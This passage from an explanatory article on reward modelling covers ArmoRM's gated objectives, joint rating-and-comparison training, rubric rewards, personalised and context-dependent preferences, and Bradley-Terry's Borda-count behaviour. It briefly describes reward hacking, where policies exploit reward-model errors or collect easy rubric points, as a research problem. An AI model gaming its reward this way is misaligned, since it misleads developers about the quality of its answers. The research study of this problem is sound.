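Wang and colleagues then added a linear layer that predicts 19 objectives from that representation. The ratings came from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and counted "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept similar objectives separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and helpfulness in UltraFeedback, because different judges had followed different instructions. No example had ratings for all 19 objectives, so they computed the loss only on the ratings each example had.

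Most of the predicted scores rose with verbosity, and a weighted sum of them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted each score:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each objective's adjusted score is its original score minus λ times the verbosity score. λ is chosen separately for each objective so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a long answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.35, while a shorter one with 0.7 and 0.4 drops to 0.5 and now ranks higher. The subtraction also penalises answers that are long for a good reason. It removes the correlation only across the dataset as a whole, so the scores may still favour length on particular kinds of prompt.

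The weights come from a small neural network called the gate. It takes the backbone's representation of the prompt, without the response, and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The reward R is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. Wang and colleagues wanted the weights to vary with the prompt because safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to dangerous answers and hardly at all when it is a request for help with mathematics.

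Nobody told the gate what the right weights were. It learned them from about a million comparisons in ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss and this formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

Training also adjusts the number β, which scales up the rewards. Without it, most gaps between rewards would be far smaller than 1 and the predictions would stay close to 50%. ArmoRM is therefore still a Bradley-Terry model, but its reward consists of named parts.

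The gate can reverse a ranking even when the scores stay the same. Suppose, with just two objectives, that response A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while response B gets 0.6 and 0.9. Two different prompts could each have a pair of responses with these scores:

| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with algebra | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
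| Advice on mixing cleaning products | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

With β = 10, the model gives A an 83% chance of winning on the algebra prompt and a 13% chance on the cleaning prompt.

### What the objectives and the gate contribute

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The published conference version of the paper adds a model with 19 fixed weights, which Wang and colleagues learned in the same way as the gate but which don't change with the prompt:

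| Section of RewardBench | Bradley-Terry backbone | 19 objectives, fixed weights | 19 objectives, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat-Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older datasets (half weight) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |

The overall gain of 5.4 points doesn't isolate the effect of scoring several objectives, because ArmoRM's added layers also learned from 585,000 rated examples and a million comparisons. Some of this data was probably new to the backbone. The comparisons include 80,000 pairs from a dataset on mathematical reasoning, and reasoning is one of the two sections that improved most.

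With fixed weights, the objectives and extra data together added only 1.3 points. Letting the weights depend on the prompt added another 4.1. But the gate that sets these weights has about six million parameters, while the fixed version has 19 weights, so the gate could learn far more from the same comparisons. Testing whether named objectives help would require training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on all the extra data, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

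### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Good ratings are scarce, and the shortage affects how well reward models perform. HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, has only about 20,000 samples because its developers checked the human ratings several times. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind GPM) reports that a 2-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2 averaged 55.8% on RewardBench. With UltraFeedback's 240,000 GPT ratings, it averaged 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

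Their ICLR 2026 paper argues that ratings and comparisons work better together. Their model has one backbone with two linear layers on top. One layer outputs a Bradley-Terry reward and learns from comparisons, while the other predicts ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the two datasets don't need to contain the same responses. Unlike in ArmoRM, training also updates the backbone, so both ratings and comparisons can improve the representation that the two layers share.

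Both outputs improved in all four of the main tests on RewardBench:

| Base model and data | Bradley-Terry alone | Bradley-Terry, joint training | Ratings alone | Ratings, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| 2 billion parameters, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
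| 7 billion parameters, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

The joint model was trained on more data than either model it was compared with, which could explain part of the gain. A smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model controls for this by using UltraFeedback for both losses, converting its ratings into comparisons for the Bradley-Terry layer. Bradley-Terry alone averaged 52.9% and ratings alone 50.0%, while the joint model's two outputs averaged 56.4% and 56.3%. The benefit therefore doesn't require new responses, though all these models score close to chance.

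An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate like ArmoRM's scored 90.4%, the same as ArmoRM, with about a sixteenth of the data. (This average is higher than 89.0 because it leaves out the older datasets.) The two results are hard to compare because the newer model started from Llama 3.1 and learned from a different set of comparisons. Data choice may matter more than the number of objectives, since the same paper lists Skywork-Reward, a model of the same size with a single score, at 93.1%.

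Zhang, Liu and colleagues mainly study reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They trained policies with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. Under an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, the policy's answers became more complex and verbose while their scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under the joint model's Bradley-Terry reward, all five scores rose. These scores came from the joint model's own rating layer, so they aren't independent evidence. In a separate check, GPT-4o compared policies from a related experiment on 500 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with the joint model in 76% of cases and the one trained with the ordinary reward in 24%.

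Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models worked less well. In a best-of-N test, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the separate rating model was so weak.

The theoretical part of the argument is less convincing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that a high Bradley-Terry reward r guarantees a minimum for the average predicted rating:

average rating ≥ c × r − ε

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the model. A higher reward raises the guaranteed minimum for the average rating but not necessarily the average itself. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, rewards of 2 and 1 guarantee averages of at least 0 and −0.5, so the higher reward could go with the lower average, such as 0.1 against 0.9. The proof also assumes that the ratings, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference. This is plausible for correctness and coherence but less so for objectives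 that compete, such as brevity and thoroughness, where separate scores would be most useful.

### How far people can interpret the scores

Wang and colleagues designed ArmoRM partly so that people could see why it scores one response above another. If 40% of a reward came from helpfulness and 60% from length, developers would notice the bias and could change the weights.

A worked example in the documentation for *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)* suggests that the model's weights are much harder to understand than its predicted ratings. For a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful", its predictions for the five HelpSteer objectives are all within about 0.7 of the human ratings, which is reasonably close on a scale from 0 to 4. But the largest weight is 0.20 for code complexity, even though the prompt doesn't involve code. The next largest in magnitude are −0.11 for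 verbosity and 0.08 for instruction following.

Code complexity has no obvious connection with synonyms, but the Bradley-Terry loss favours any weights that predict people's choices, even if those weights don't fit the names of the objectives. The code-complexity score comes from ratings of answers about code, so what it measures in a list of adjectives is unclear.

Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the insides of reward models, to compare ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward on about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In Skywork-Reward, half of the final reward gap between two responses had appeared about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pair tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, half of the gap had appeared earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the point varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf also listed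 the ten components that contributed most to the reward for each kind of pair. The lists for different kinds of pair overlapped by 82% to 100% in Skywork-Reward and by 43% to 67% in ArmoRM.

Nadaf attributes these differences to ArmoRM's multi-objective design, but that can't fully explain them. Wang and colleagues took ArmoRM's internal layers from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and froze them before adding any objectives. Only the final step, which computes scores from those layers, is different. By default, the library also represents ArmoRM's reward as the plain average of its 19 objectives, ignoring the gate. Comparing ArmoRM with its own backbone would show how much the objectives matter, without the differences in training data between ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward.

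Other results from the library also give little support to the idea that named objectives make a reward model transparent. Nadaf found a direction in each model's internal representation for each of six concepts, including helpfulness and verbosity, and measured how closely it aligns with the reward. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the six concepts scored 0.25 to 0.34 in Skywork-Reward but only −0.05 to 0.08 in ArmoRM.

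A component's contribution to the reward also poorly predicts how much the reward depends on it. Nadaf swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how much the reward changed. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it averaged −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork-Reward, though each average covers only three pairs of responses.

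### What a weighted sum can't represent

For any one prompt, ArmoRM uses fixed weights to combine its objective scores into one number per response, so its preferences are always transitive. This restriction comes from reducing the scores to one number. A model that instead compared the same predicted scores objective by objective could reproduce the cyclic preferences of a reader who picks whichever poem wins on more criteria.

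The weights also average over people. Suppose half the annotators judge gift suggestions mainly by price and the other half mainly by originality, and both groups compare a cheap but dull gift with an expensive but original one. The gate's only input is the prompt, so it can't distinguish the groups, and the best fit gives the two gifts equal rewards. A developer could replace the gate with each user's own weights and leave the objectives as they are. This would help when people agree about the scores but weigh them differently, but not when they disagree about the scores themselves. If half the readers rate a joke 1 for humour and half rate it 5, the prediction that minimises squared error is 3, a rating none of them gave.

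Even for a single reader, a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Suppose three goldfish poems get these scores out of 10:

| Poem | Humour | Rhyme | Equal weights | 80% humour | 80% rhyme | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor B beats C on both objectives, and a reader who dislikes any serious flaw would choose C. But no weights rank C first, because the better of A and B always totals at least 5, which is more than C's total. A gate doesn't help, because it only sets the weights, and any weights rank C below another poem.

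On a graph of humour against rhyme, C lies below the straight line from A to B. The frontier is the set of responses that no other response beats on every objective. Because C is below the line, the frontier bends inwards and is called non-convex. If C scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and win whenever the weight on humour was between 37.5% and 62.5%.

Other scalarisations can rank C, the compromise, first. Two examples are taking each poem's lower score and multiplying its two scores, which gives 16 for C and 9 for each of the others. These rules still produce one number per poem, so they can't represent cycles either. A policy that wrote A and B equally often would average 5 on both objectives, which looks better than C, but every reader would get a poem with a serious flaw.

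### Rubrics written for each prompt

ArmoRM applies the same 19 objectives to every prompt. Much of the newer work instead uses rubrics, which are checklists specific to a prompt. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains, each criterion has a weight, which is negative for something the response should avoid. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights, kept between 0 and 1.

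This is another weighted sum, so a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 4 points for the correct dose, 2 for a warning about side effects, 2 for advice on when to see a doctor and 1 for a clear layout. An answer with only the correct dose gets 4/9, or 0.44. An answer with the wrong dose and everything else gets 0.56. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this as reward hacking, since a policy can raise its reward by collecting the easy points. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if a response meets every criterion in it. An answer with the wrong dose would then lose all the points in that group, but so could an answer with the correct dose and no warning.

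*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a less drastic approach. It builds a graph of how the criteria depend on one another and uses it to adjust the judge's scores before adding them up. For example, an explanation of why a dose is safe should earn little credit if the dose is wrong. *Focal Reward* (2026) explicitly treats combining criteria as a scalarisation problem and studies how best to solve it with the rubric and judge fixed.

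*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that earlier multi-objective methods mostly assume a fixed set of objectives, so they don't directly apply when the criteria change from prompt to prompt. It proposes replacing scalarisation with an alternating form of training.

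## Preferences that depend on context

A rubric written for one prompt rarely fits another, because the qualities that matter change with the request. Researchers say that these preferences depend on context, but they use "context" to mean several things. Suppose a user wants a leaving present for a colleague. Price matters more if the user sets a limit of $10 than if they ask for something memorable. If they do neither, the best suggestion depends on who is asking. A $60 pen may look reasonable beside a $200 watch but extravagant beside a $5 mug. An annotator who can't decide between the pen and the mug may pick whichever appears first. A better model would help with some of these problems, but others need better data.

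### When the prompt supplies the context

An ordinary reward model can handle the $10 limit because its input includes the prompt. It can learn to score cheap gifts higher for one prompt and memorable ones higher for another, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't restrict how rewards change between prompts. ArmoRM's gate makes the change explicit by setting new weights for each prompt, but ArmoRM still gives each response a single reward. If a reward model's scores don't reflect the price limit, it probably needs more training data or a stronger base model rather than a different kind of output.

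### When the prompt leaves something out

Many prompts omit a fact that would reverse the preference. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) gives the example of a medical question, where the better answer may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Annotators have to guess the missing fact, and the reward model is trained without a record of their guesses. Anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input is called hidden context.

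Pitis and colleagues propose predicting preferences in two steps: first settle the context, then compare the responses given that context. They prove that the error in the predicted reward gap between two responses has a limit:

error ≤ error given the true context + difference between the predictions for the true and assumed contexts

Suppose a technical answer should score 2 points higher than a simple one if the user is a doctor. The model predicts a gap of 1.5 for doctors and −1 for patients. If the user is correctly identified as a doctor, the error is 0.5. If the user is misidentified as a patient, the upper limit on the error is that 0.5 plus the difference of 2.5 between the two predictions. The total is 3, which is also the actual error here.

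A more detailed context makes the comparison easier but is harder to guess. At the extreme, a context that stated which response is best would make the comparison trivial, but working out that context would be as hard as writing the response.

To test the comparison step alone, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset of "reasonable preference reversals" (RPR). In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class and the second for a student in a business competition. Every pair of responses comes with two such contexts that reverse the preference, so a model that ignores the context can get only half the answers right. Without the context, all the models scored between 49% and 52%. With it, they did much better:

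| Model | Context is a one-sentence criterion | Context is a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The trained model had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same process. On another team's dataset, training improved its accuracy less, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

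Models not trained on RPR sometimes ignored the context. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters still favoured the normally better response 86.5% of the time on one dataset. The model trained on RPR favoured it 29.3% of the time.

Guessing the context was less successful with real preferences. For 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 suggested a context after reading the prompt and both responses. This raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the voter had chosen, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the voter's choice. A better model can therefore use context well, but someone still has to supply it. Developers could ask users for the missing facts or ask annotators to record their assumptions.

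### Inferring what a user wants

A user's earlier choices can also reveal some of the hidden context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. Their trained model predicted 53% of these choices without a profile and 80% with the true one. It predicted 64% with a profile that GPT-4 had inferred from two choices, and 76% with one inferred from 32.

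Variational preference learning (VPL) builds this inference into the reward model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads several comparisons by one user and outputs a normal distribution over a vector, z, which summarises the user's tastes. The reward model takes a sample of z as an extra input. Training minimises:

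loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + KL(distribution of z for this user, prior distribution of z)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with a reward that depends on the user. The second keeps the distribution of z close to a common starting point (the prior) unless the user's comparisons provide enough evidence to move it.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two simulated users. One always chose the more helpful response, and the other always chose the more honest one. They removed pairs on which the users agreed, so a single reward for both users could do little better than chance. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, Bradley-Terry scored 47% and VPL scored 76%. With the much smaller GPT-2, VPL scored 75% for two simulated users but only 61% for four.

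PAL, another user-conditioned reward model, uses the ideal point model from mid-century psychology, in which each person has an ideal response and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In PAL, a person's ideal is a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from everybody's data. For example, suppose only length matters and the prototypes are summaries of 50 and 200 words. A user with weights of 80% and 20% has an ideal length of 80 words, so they prefer a 60-word summary to a 120-word one. To add a new user, PAL needs to learn only that user's weights. Each person's preferences are still transitive, but majority preferences across several people can form cycles if responses differ in more than one dimension.

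Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts using artificial preferences, with most users always preferring the longer summary and the rest always preferring the shorter one. They report 93% accuracy for users in the training data and 92% for new users after ten comparisons each, compared with 55% for new users under an earlier personalised method. The 2024 preprint of the same work, by Chen, Rege and colleagues, found almost no benefit from modelling differences between people when tested on annotators' real choices. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They suggest that the data collection had removed most of the disagreement, since the annotators followed a strict rubric and kept their jobs only if they agreed with the researchers often enough.

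Later methods show a similar difference between simulated users and real people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a family of reward models that represent each user with a few numbers. One of these, LoRe, learns a set of reward functions that all users share and gives each user their own weights. Variational reward factorization (VRF), from Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also estimates how uncertain those weights are and relies less on uncertain predictions during training. Lee and colleagues compared the methods using a base model with 0.6 billion parameters:

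| Reward model | Simulated users with very diverse tastes | Real people (PRISM dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, same reward for everybody | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

On data from real people, the best method beat the shared reward by only 1.7 points in accuracy. VRF improved calibration more than accuracy. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 under Bradley-Terry. The small gain in accuracy may be due to a lack of data rather than to similar tastes, because people in PRISM had an average of only 5.7 conversations each.

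Some newer methods describe the user in words instead. SynthesizeMe, for example, writes a persona based on a user's comparisons and gives it to a language model that judges pairs of responses (*Rethinking Personalized Generation*, 2026). *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models became less accurate when given a user's past questions directly. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned those questions into criteria for the current request. This fits the RPR results, where models did better with a short criterion than with a scenario they had to interpret.

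Better models would help here, but only if developers have enough choices from each person and let people apply their own criteria, because a strict rubric hides the differences the models are supposed to learn.

### When the other options change the choice

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. This assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, underlies the Luce model. The model extends Bradley-Terry to several options by making each option's chance of being chosen proportional to its weight.

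The standard counterexample to the Luce model involves a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The Luce model gives each of the three options a third of the choices. But the commuter doesn't care about colour, so they should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. This raises the odds of driving over taking the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

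More flexible pairwise models don't solve this problem. In the bus example, all three pairs split evenly. They would also split evenly for three quite different options that people like equally, such as a car, a train and a bicycle, but people offered all three would choose each a third of the time. The pairwise probabilities are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these probabilities can predict both sets of choices.

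Extra options can even make an existing one more popular. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky offered people either $6 or an elegant pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen:

| Option | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 64% | 52% |
| Elegant pen | 36% | 46% |
| Less attractive pen | not offered | 2% |

One paper found that people chose an elegant pen more often when a less attractive pen was also offered, even though hardly anyone wanted the less attractive one. This is called the decoy effect. The same paper describes a compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option. People split evenly between cameras costing $170 and $240, but when a $470 camera was also offered, 57% chose the $240 one and only 22% chose the cheapest.

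Unlike the bus example, these results can't come from people who choose according to fixed rankings, even if their rankings differ. With fixed rankings, a new option can make people choose the other options less often, but not more often. A pairwise preference model can't represent these effects either. When it compares the elegant pen with $6, its input doesn't include the other pen, so its prediction is the same whether or not people saw that pen.

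It is unclear how much this matters for judgements of text. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that the decoy effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of comparing numbers. But annotators often see several responses at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs that don't record which other responses the annotator saw.

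A model that reads the whole set of responses could learn context effects if its training data record which responses were shown together. This would be useful for an app that shows three gift ideas at once, where a second, similar pen would add little. Usually, though, the user sees only one response, so a decoy effect in the training data reflects only which responses annotators happened to see together. Developers would do better to vary those groupings during annotation than to build a model that reproduces the effect.

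### When the way of asking changes the answer

Some judgements change even when the options stay the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations don't record a preference at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences about responses and that the annotation task measures them.
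2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In Converse's 1964 study of political surveys, many people's answers to the same question at different times were barely related.
3. People often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. For example, a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate lead to different choices.
4. People can understand the same question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.
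5. These problems are especially common with unfamiliar questions and questions about values, which matter a great deal for alignment.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether responses measure preferences before deciding how to combine them. They don't claim that all annotations are unreliable, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They divide annotations into four types:

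| Type | What produces the answer | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or isn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
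| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully formed | Use it for training |

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks. Researchers can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these checks can detect an annotator who consistently understands "helpful" in an unintended way. Detecting this requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

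In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as genuine. These proportions describe only cases selected for inconsistency, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgement of what someone could plausibly have a preference about. Some scores may also have differed because people in PRISM began each conversation by scoring up to four models' responses side by side, so the same greeting could have looked good or bad depending on the others.

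In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls scores of 100 and 0. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

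Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict annotators rather than careful ones. The researchers say it is unknown whether filtering improves reward models. Both datasets use numerical ratings, so some of the inconsistency may come from the scale and might not appear in direct comparisons.

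One objection is that a better model of noise could handle these problems. For order effects, that is largely true. If annotators favour whichever response appears first, developers can add a constant b to the preference score, much as sports analysts allow for home advantage:

preference score = r(first response) − r(second response) + b

With b = 0.4, the first of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time. If developers randomise the order and record it, they can estimate b and leave it out when they use the rewards. (Language models used as judges have a similar position bias.)

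A better model can't recover a preference that annotators don't have. An even split between two poems can mean that annotators have firm but opposing preferences, or that they are guessing. If developers ask the same annotators again later, those with firm preferences will mostly repeat their choice, while about half of those who were guessing will change it.

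## What a single reward learns from people who disagree

Developers usually train one reward model on data from all their annotators, including those with firm but opposing preferences. No single reward can match everyone, so training produces a compromise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what that compromise is.

They write the utility of a response as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, which the reward model can't see. Each comparison comes with its own z, drawn at random. The preference probability is then:

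P(a beats b) = share of cases in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), counting ties as half

The hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the criterion in use. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both gets no label showing which criterion applied. The hidden context can also be error. If z adds independent normal noise to every response, the formula becomes Thurstone's model, so the same mathematics covers both annotators' mistakes and differences in what they want.

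### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. One thing it learns from this feedback is whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10:

average utility = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

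Mentioning the grant does more good than harm on average, but answers that mention it win only 20% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry therefore gives them a reward 1.39 lower than answers that leave it out. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time, reinforcement learning reduces this to 20% with β = 1, and to about one answer in a million with β = 0.1.

The result would be the same if low-income students gained 1,000 units or only 0.1, because comparisons don't record the strength of a preference.

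### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

With only two responses, the majority's choice gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more responses, Bradley-Terry training ranks them by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the others. The name comes from an equivalent voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century, in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it.

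The proof starts from the fact that the best fit matches each response's total wins. For every response a:

sum over c of sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of P(a beats c)

Both sums run over all the responses, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity to Zermelo, though the early versions assumed that choices follow Bradley-Terry. The newer theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it applies however people disagree.

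Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that the Borda count can disagree with both average utility and majority preference. Response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the rest. C has a utility of 2 for everybody. In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C with 60%, and B beats C with 90%. A also has the highest average utility, but B has the highest Borda count because it wins more votes in total across its two comparisons.

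| Response | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward (with C at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 25% | 0 |

A has the highest average utility and is the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest reward, as in the earlier three-player game. Without C, A would get the highest reward. So including a response that hardly anyone would choose can change which of two better responses the policy learns to write.

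The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. If annotators compared A with B and A with C but never B with C, the fit would put A first, 0.41 above each of the others. Uneven sampling is harmless only if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same source. The rewards then follow the average win rate against responses from that source.

The theorem also assumes that the reward function can give any response any reward, but a real reward model has to infer rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is a linear function of fixed features cannot always reproduce the Borda ranking. A large network that trains all its layers has more freedom, but the theorem still holds only approximately for it.

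Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the approximation in a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for everybody. A response above 0.8 had a utility of twice its number for half the people and zero for the other half, so its average utility also equaled its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. Response 0.9 only ties with response 0.4 on the Borda count, because half the people rank 0.9 near the top and half rank it at the bottom.

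### What comparisons can reveal about average utility

The reward ranking does match average utility if hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for every response. (They also exclude some unusual distributions, but normal and uniform noise both qualify.) The college-aid example doesn't meet this condition, because the deviations are −2.2 for most students and +8.8 for the rest when the answer mentions the grant, but zero for everyone when it doesn't.

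No other training method can fully solve the problem using comparisons alone. The proof uses two responses and two possible worlds. One response is worth 0 to everybody in both worlds. In the first world, the other response is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to half, for an average of −1. People split 50 to 50 in both worlds, so any method must learn the same reward in both and get the order wrong in at least one. More data or a more flexible model such as GPM won't help.

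Ratings could distinguish the two worlds, because a reward model that minimises squared error on people's true utilities learns the average utility exactly. Real ratings are less reliable because annotators use the scale differently.

The impossibility proof also relies on everyone choosing consistently. If people choose more randomly when they care less, comparisons contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each student's choices follow Bradley-Terry, and that the well-off students lose 0.1 from reading about the grant while the low-income students gain 1, the same ratio as before. Mentioning the grant now wins 48% of comparisons among the well-off students and 73% among the low-income students. It wins 53% overall, so it gets the higher reward.

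*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much this helps. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses A over B with probability sigmoid(k × difference in utility). The best response can then have an average utility at most this many times that of the Borda winner:

(k/2 × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)))²

With very noisy choices (k = 1), the factor is 1.17, so the Borda winner gives people at least 85% of the best possible average. With k = 10, where people almost always choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0, the guarantee falls to 4%, and with perfectly consistent choices it disappears. It is unclear where real annotators fall in this range. If a well-off student barely minds the grant information but always chooses the answer without it, those choices don't show that the preference is weak.

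### Misreporting

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Suppose three readers rank three poems A, B, C, and two others rank them B, A, C. A has a Borda count of 80% and B has 70%, so A gets the higher reward. The two readers who like B best can change this by claiming to prefer C to A. A's count then drops to 60% while B's stays at 70%, so the policy learns to write B.

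*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training process as strategyproof if no annotator can expect a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows gains up to a small ε. Paid annotators who each label a small part of a dataset have little reason to misreport, and they would need a good idea of how others will answer. An organised group of users whose feedback trains a public chatbot has more to gain.

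### In defence of the Borda count

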